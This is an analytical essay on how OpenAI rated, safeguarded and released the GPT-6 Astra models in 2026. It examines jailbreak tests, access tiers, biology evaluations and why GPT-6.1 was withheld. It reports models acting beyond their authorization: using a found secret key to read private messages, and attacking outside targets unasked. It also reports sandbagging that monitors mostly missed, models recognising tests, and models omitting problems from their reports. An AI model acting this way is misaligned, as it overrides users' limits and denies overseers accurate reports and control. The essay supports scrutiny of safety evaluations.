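Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both released models had OpenAI's highest cyber rating, so capability alone can't explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also had to weigh how well the safeguards worked, who would get access, and what each model did without being asked.

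### How OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure that the model had Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, based on test results from the previous few days. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

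GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had stayed at High. OpenAI found that it could discover flaws and write pieces of exploits but could not put together a complete attack on its own.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in Chrome's code engine. OpenAI didn't fully trust this score, because Astra's training data may have described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

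The most persuasive evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. If they had missed this, they would have reported a success against a weaker target than the one people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

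The Critical definition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack carried out end to end. One browser and one operating system hardly count as many. Irregular's tests provide broader evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest and didn't break into any fully hardened target, so it is reasonable to argue that it fell short of the definition. OpenAI was still right to use the higher rating, because too low a rating could leave a very dangerous model with too little protection, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience of too high a rating. AISI's later results on Zero Energy also supported the rating.

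### Was the safeguard evidence strong enough?

Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm, so the case for release depended on the safeguards.

OpenAI's headline comparison, in which Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly. The 91.5% figure is more reliable because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which reduces the chance that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar tricks. The test covered the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version.

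A more useful test combined the two kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's testers used known cyber jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on, and ran ExploitBench to see whether the model would write exploits. None of the known jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, produced an exploit that counted. ExploitBench, on which Astra had scored 100%, therefore also measured what an attacker could get past the safeguards. This is better than OpenAI's old practice of repeating capability tests on the protected model, because the testers were trying to defeat the protection.

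The testers then looked for new jailbreaks and found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put fixes in place, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks the testers found, how long each took to find, or how good the resulting help was. For the hospital gang, those details matter more than whether last year's jailbreaks still work.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how long they searched. A failed search is weaker evidence than it used to be, because in February UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

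Readers also can't tell from OpenAI's figures for automated testing whether testing kept up as the model became more dangerous. One measured part of the work on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of A100 computing time, compared with over 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may not have tested Astra any less, because the new figure leaves out part of the work and OpenAI's attack software had become more efficient.

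The published evidence supports the claims that Astra resists known jailbreaks well and that several skilled teams failed to find a serious new one. It doesn't show that a patient, well-funded attacker would fail. The OpenAI system card is a public summary of a longer Safeguards Report, which the company keeps private partly because it could help attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have seen evidence strong enough to justify the release, but outsiders can't verify that.

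### One model with several levels of access

The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cyber security customers got the model on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow. People on the free and cheapest plans did not get it. A gang that expects a ransom can afford a better plan, so restricting what each account can do matters more than restricting which plans include the model.

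OpenAI measured how often Astra completed two kinds of work with and without Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that proves a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The capability is the same in both columns, but the risk is very different. An ordinary user who asks plainly for an exploit will almost never get one, while an approved user usually will. OpenAI notes that its published exploit-test results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access. An approved customer therefore gets much of the ability that led OpenAI to rate the model Critical.

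Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of it outside the programme's purpose, and monitoring continues. But for approved users, safety depends heavily on whether OpenAI chose the right people and whether criminals can take over their accounts. To guard against takeovers, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. In its description of the programme, it doesn't report any test of how hard it is to get approved under false pretences or to steal an approved account. Clymer and colleagues would have a second red team measure this, which seems well worth doing given the jump from 2.4% to 92%.

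At the other extreme, accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version of Astra that refuses most requests that could help both defenders and attackers. This could stop the hospital gang from learning much after its first few suspicious questions. It could also make Astra nearly useless for a security researcher whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake.

Anthropic and Google also keep the most cyber-capable versions of their current models behind separate levels of access, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had been stricter with Mythos Preview, which it did not release publicly, so the gang had no account from which to jailbreak it. OpenAI released Astra to paying customers and restricted only some of its abilities, which made the model useful to far more people but also let any subscriber try to break its safeguards.

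### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders tested Astra's capabilities more thoroughly than its safeguards. Irregular ran three sets of cyber tests, and SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Astra on biology. SecureBio also tested the protected version, using requests it had chosen. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

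On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra's answers were safe 99.8% of the time. The gap between that and SecureBio's 82.9% shows how much a refusal rate depends on who writes the requests. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure is wrong, because SecureBio may have wanted refusals where OpenAI's policy allows an answer, and SecureBio has pointed out that answers vary a good deal in how risky they are. SecureBio's result also shows a drawback that OpenAI's launch summary didn't mention, which is that the share of harmless biology requests Astra failed to answer rose from 1% to nearly 5%.

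OpenAI's account of its jailbreak testing doesn't mention AISI. Before release, the institute published work on what Astra does unasked and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. In one set of simulations OpenAI reported, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI's fuller report later in September gave a higher rate of 29.2%, so the 12% figure was still very uncertain when OpenAI released the model.

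AISI also ran out of time to finish testing whether Astra would evade monitors while working as an agent, though it found that the model had abilities that could help it do so, such as solving harder problems without writing down its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour it saw was not strong evidence about the model either way.

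OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these doubts, but they mean that no outside tester publicly endorsed the whole decision. The outside evidence supported the conclusion that Astra was a much more capable attacker than its predecessor. It did not settle how well Astra would behave or how long its safeguards would last against a determined expert.

### Known biological threats, but not new ones

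OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, the level that covers help with known threats, and relied on the matching safeguards, which it kept in place. For Critical, the level that covers new threats, it relied on its conclusion that Astra wasn't capable enough to reach that level.

For the High level, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge, and Astra exceeded the warning score on three. On one of those three, it answered about 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer about 16 others fully. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which raised the result from about 63% to 90%, above the warning score of 80%. Leaving them out would have given about 38 of 44, or 86%, so Astra would have exceeded the warning score either way.

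For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which the model had to predict biological results. The data came from real experiments on harmless or disabled viruses and an ordinary human protein, and most of it was unpublished. On the last test in the table, a lower score is better.

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus would assemble | 0.528 | | 0.600 |
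| How mutations would affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells some bat coronaviruses could enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations a virus of bacteria would develop | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did no better overall, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. Astra scored far below the warning score on three tests and closer to it on the first. But OpenAI admits the warning scores were hard to set. For the three newest tests, it relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a baseline calculation. Nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.75 at predicting which cells a virus enters could help someone design a weapon, or whether a score of 0.45 would rule that out.

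Sandbagging is a more serious problem for this argument. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid getting caught. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly held back.

There is no evidence that Astra did this on its own in the biology tests, although it scored zero on one older test. The model had to find the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, but it wasn't told that there was only one. Someone who knew this and guessed would be right a fifth of the time, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra may have picked several proteins or none, in which case its score reflects how it answered more than what it knew. OpenAI has since retired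 the test, partly because the name of a setting gave away the number of correct answers.

If OpenAI is wrong that a model is below Critical, the High safeguards will still hinder misuse. They may not be enough, because OpenAI designed them mainly to stop novices who need repeated help, and an expert working on something new might need only a few good answers.

### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

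Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation in late September that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

Misuse safeguards do very little about this. Suppose the hospital's IT manager asks the model to find out why the booking system sends reminders twice. The request is harmless, so the model shouldn't refuse it. The manager is who they claim to be, and banning the account would make no sense. If the model then finds a password and uses it to read private messages, a classifier that looks for malware may not flag it.

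OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks with new endings written by the model. In one simulation, the model was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read workplace messages without permission. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the replayed tasks for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was low and improving, but it would still mean more than 600 incidents in a million similar tasks.

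So the released model also strayed sometimes, and the decision must have depended on how often and how badly GPT-6.1 strayed. The explanation quoted by Bloomberg doesn't include a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was far worse than GPT-6 Astra, or only slightly worse and held to a higher standard after a summer of incidents.

OpenAI has a safeguard for this problem, a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can pause or stop a conversation. But OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss things and that harm can happen before it intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the work. OpenAI describes the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and the monitor as an extra layer. Holding back GPT-6.1 was consistent with that view, because releasing it and relying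 on the monitor to catch its mistakes would have made the monitor the main protection.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, nearly two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cyber security and High for biology and chemistry.

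One test used flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra was able to run arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5%, at a quarter of Astra's price per token. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol only High and given it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6, so the cheaper Sol line went from High to Critical in eight weeks.

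It's less clear how much better the new Astra is. thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. One possible explanation is that GPT-6.2 had already read about some of the flaws in OpenAI's test. They were new to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2's training data may run later. The Critical rating doesn't depend on this, since the older model had already reached that level.

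In early tests, both of OpenAI's new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so the company made them refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that they are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work, and that OpenAI accepts that its stricter limits get in the way of some legitimate research. Refusing more kinds of request is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily make a jailbreak harder to find, because a prompt that gets round the rules may work just as well when there are more of them. Developers also can't rely on safeguard tests of an earlier version of a model, because a new version can be less resistant to jailbreaks, as happened here.

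OpenAI made up for part of this by restricting access. thezvi quotes its plan to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a smaller, separately approved group, under the name Daybreak Red. This limits what criminals could do with a stolen account, since fewer accounts have reduced refusals, but it doesn't stop an ordinary subscriber from using a good jailbreak.

According to UNIAN, OpenAI responded to AISI's Zero Energy results by pointing to the public version's stricter limits. This is a fair point about what an ordinary customer can do. But once everyone agrees that the model can take over a company's network, the response depends on how well the limits hold, and they had just got worse in testing. OpenAI could have made a much stronger case by reporting how many hours an expert needs to get past them.

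It is also unclear what the other tests of GPT-6.2 measured. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI found little progress in biology, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed OpenAI's tests and held back, though the two groups may simply have tested different skills. Training a copy of the model on worked examples of the tasks would help decide between these explanations.

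The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. However, when reporting on their work, they were more likely to leave out problems they had run into, and OpenAI says it is still looking for the cause. Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons it gave for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may report its work better than GPT-6.1 did, but nobody outside the company can check without figures for GPT-6.1.
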